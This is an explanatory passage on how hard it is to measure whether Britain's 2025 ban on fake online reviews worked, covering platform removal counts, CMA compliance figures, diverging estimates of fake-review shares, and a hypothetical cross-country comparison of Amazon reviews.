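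Google and Trustpilot both removed more reviews in 2025, the year the British ban began, than in 2024. The law may have made the companies more vigilant, or people may have submitted more fakes in spite of it. The CMA's 90% figure means that about 49 firms changed something after receiving a letter. The CMA had checked their policies, and a site can have an excellent policy without catching any fakes.

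The effect is harder to find because it is unclear how many reviews were fake to begin with. The CMA's press release on the five investigations cites an estimate of "up to 50%" from the detection company TruthEngine, far above the 11% to 15% in the British government's own study. With estimates this far apart, experts would probably miss a fall of two or three percentage points.

A researcher could still measure a change by using the same method throughout. Overgoor and colleagues' method needs only public data, so the researcher could apply it to Amazon's British site and to its site in a country whose law stayed the same, for the years before and after April 2025. If the share of recruited reviews fell from 12% to 9% in Britain and from 12% to 11% in the other country, the estimated effect would be two percentage points. Even then, it would be hard to tell how much of that the ban caused,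 because Amazon gave its undertakings just two months after the ban began.
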